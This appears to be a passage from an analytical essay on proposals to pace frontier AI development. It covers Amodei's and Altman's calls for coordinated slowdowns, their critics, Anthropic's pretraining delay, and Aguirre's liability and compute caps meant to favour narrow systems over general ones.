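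Amodei's plan has three steps. First, labs would admit outside evaluators. Second, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei says that parts of the second are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

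Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares based on a possible $30 trillion market. If all the labs slowed down equally, the leader would keep its lead. Amodei's essay gives this some support, saying that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. But a rule that benefits a company is not necessarily harmful, and this one would also make most of the labs behind Anthropic safer.

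The October prospectus took the same position on who should slow down. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic would accept evaluators even if no other lab did, but considered the rest of its pacing plan useless unless it covered the whole industry. He also thinks the document played down how much the company would sacrifice for safety, to make it sound as much like a normal business as possible.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported. The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organisers also cite the change of policy in February. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, along with people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers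 counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Amodei's defence is what he calls the Race to the Top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The method seems more likely to spread practices that require little sacrifice than to persuade a rival to give up months of progress, which is what pacing requires.

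The second essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. It wanted more time to protect the models' weights and improve their alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. The delay went further than the prospectus had suggested, because no other lab had agreed to wait.

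The delay may not have been very expensive. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion from its share sale, so it could afford to earn a little less for a while. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently did not regard a six-week delay as a disaster. The delay is good evidence that a lab with plenty of money can put safety ahead of speed for a short time, but weaker evidence that a lab could do so if it were short of money or had fallen behind.

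Amodei still opposes a full stop, which he thinks is impossible to achieve and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He wants Congress to pass a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and block more capable models until safety catches up. The risk assessments would apply whenever a company started training a frontier model or using one internally, so a lab could not avoid them by keeping a model to itself.

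On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Like Anthropic, OpenAI argued that careful labs fall behind without shared rules. It said its own pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

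Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it comical that the head of one of the biggest AI labs was complaining about the speed of AI. The criticism is fair if OpenAI could slow the field down by itself. If its rivals would overtake it, asking for a common rule is sensible, since two competing labs can both gain from a joint delay that neither would choose alone. OpenAI has also given something up by publishing its models' prediction errors, which show competitors how far it has got, as its chief scientist acknowledged in a passage Mowshowitz quotes.

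Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures, offered to work on shared measures, and agreed that nobody should allow AI to improve itself without human oversight. He disagreed with basing a limit on prediction error, mainly because that measure leaves out later training. The disagreement matters in practice because Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that capping prediction error would at most halve the speed of progress, though he isn't sure his results for open-weight models apply to the leading labs.

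By early December, the two labs had each slowed down for a while and asked for rules to bind the other, but they had not agreed on a limit. Each had also found a reason to think that stopping alone for long would be pointless, and only a law or a verified agreement would remove that reason.

### Whether limits would favour narrow systems

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wrote a book-length case against AGI, proposes rules that would change what is profitable to build. He would cap the compute that anyone may use to train or run a model. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm caused by systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so they would have to pay even if nobody had been careless. Systems that lack one of these properties would face lighter rules, which would give companies a reason to build powerful tools instead of AGI.

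The liability rule works like a tax on generality. In the earlier illustration, a general model saved $48 million on each task and was cheaper overall from 21 tasks upwards. Let *h* be the extra liability that the general model brings on each task. The condition becomes

$$N > \frac{F}{C - s - h}$$

If *h* is $20 million, the threshold rises to 36 tasks. At $48 million or more, the general model never pays for itself. But *h* would vary greatly with the task, since a general model would create almost no liability by translating menus but might create an enormous amount by acting as a doctor. Labs might keep the general model for harmless work and build narrow systems for dangerous work, which is roughly what Aguirre wants.

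A cap on compute would have a less predictable effect, because it would leave existing general models on sale. Investors would probably first pay for better adaptation, more reinforcement learning and more products built on the permitted models, because that would be cheaper than starting again with narrow models. The effect would also depend on the level of the cap. Aguirre has suggested about 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training, but better training methods could let labs keep improving general models within that limit.

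Limits on text-prediction error would favour a different set of narrow systems. Models of proteins or the weather do not predict text, so a lab could improve them freely. However, Aguirre himself thinks employers would pay far more to replace whole workers than for tools that make their staff more productive. Investors who hoped to profit from replacing workers might therefore put less money into AI altogether instead of moving it to narrow systems. Founders who believe in AGI might look for a country with looser rules.

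Rules that target generality could also miss a dangerous narrow system. A system built only to do AI research might fall under Aguirre's lighter rules even though it could start the research feedback loop. A lab facing a strict limit on general models would have more reason to build such a system. Amodei's waiting period handles this case better because it restricts what a lab does with a model, however narrow or general the model is.
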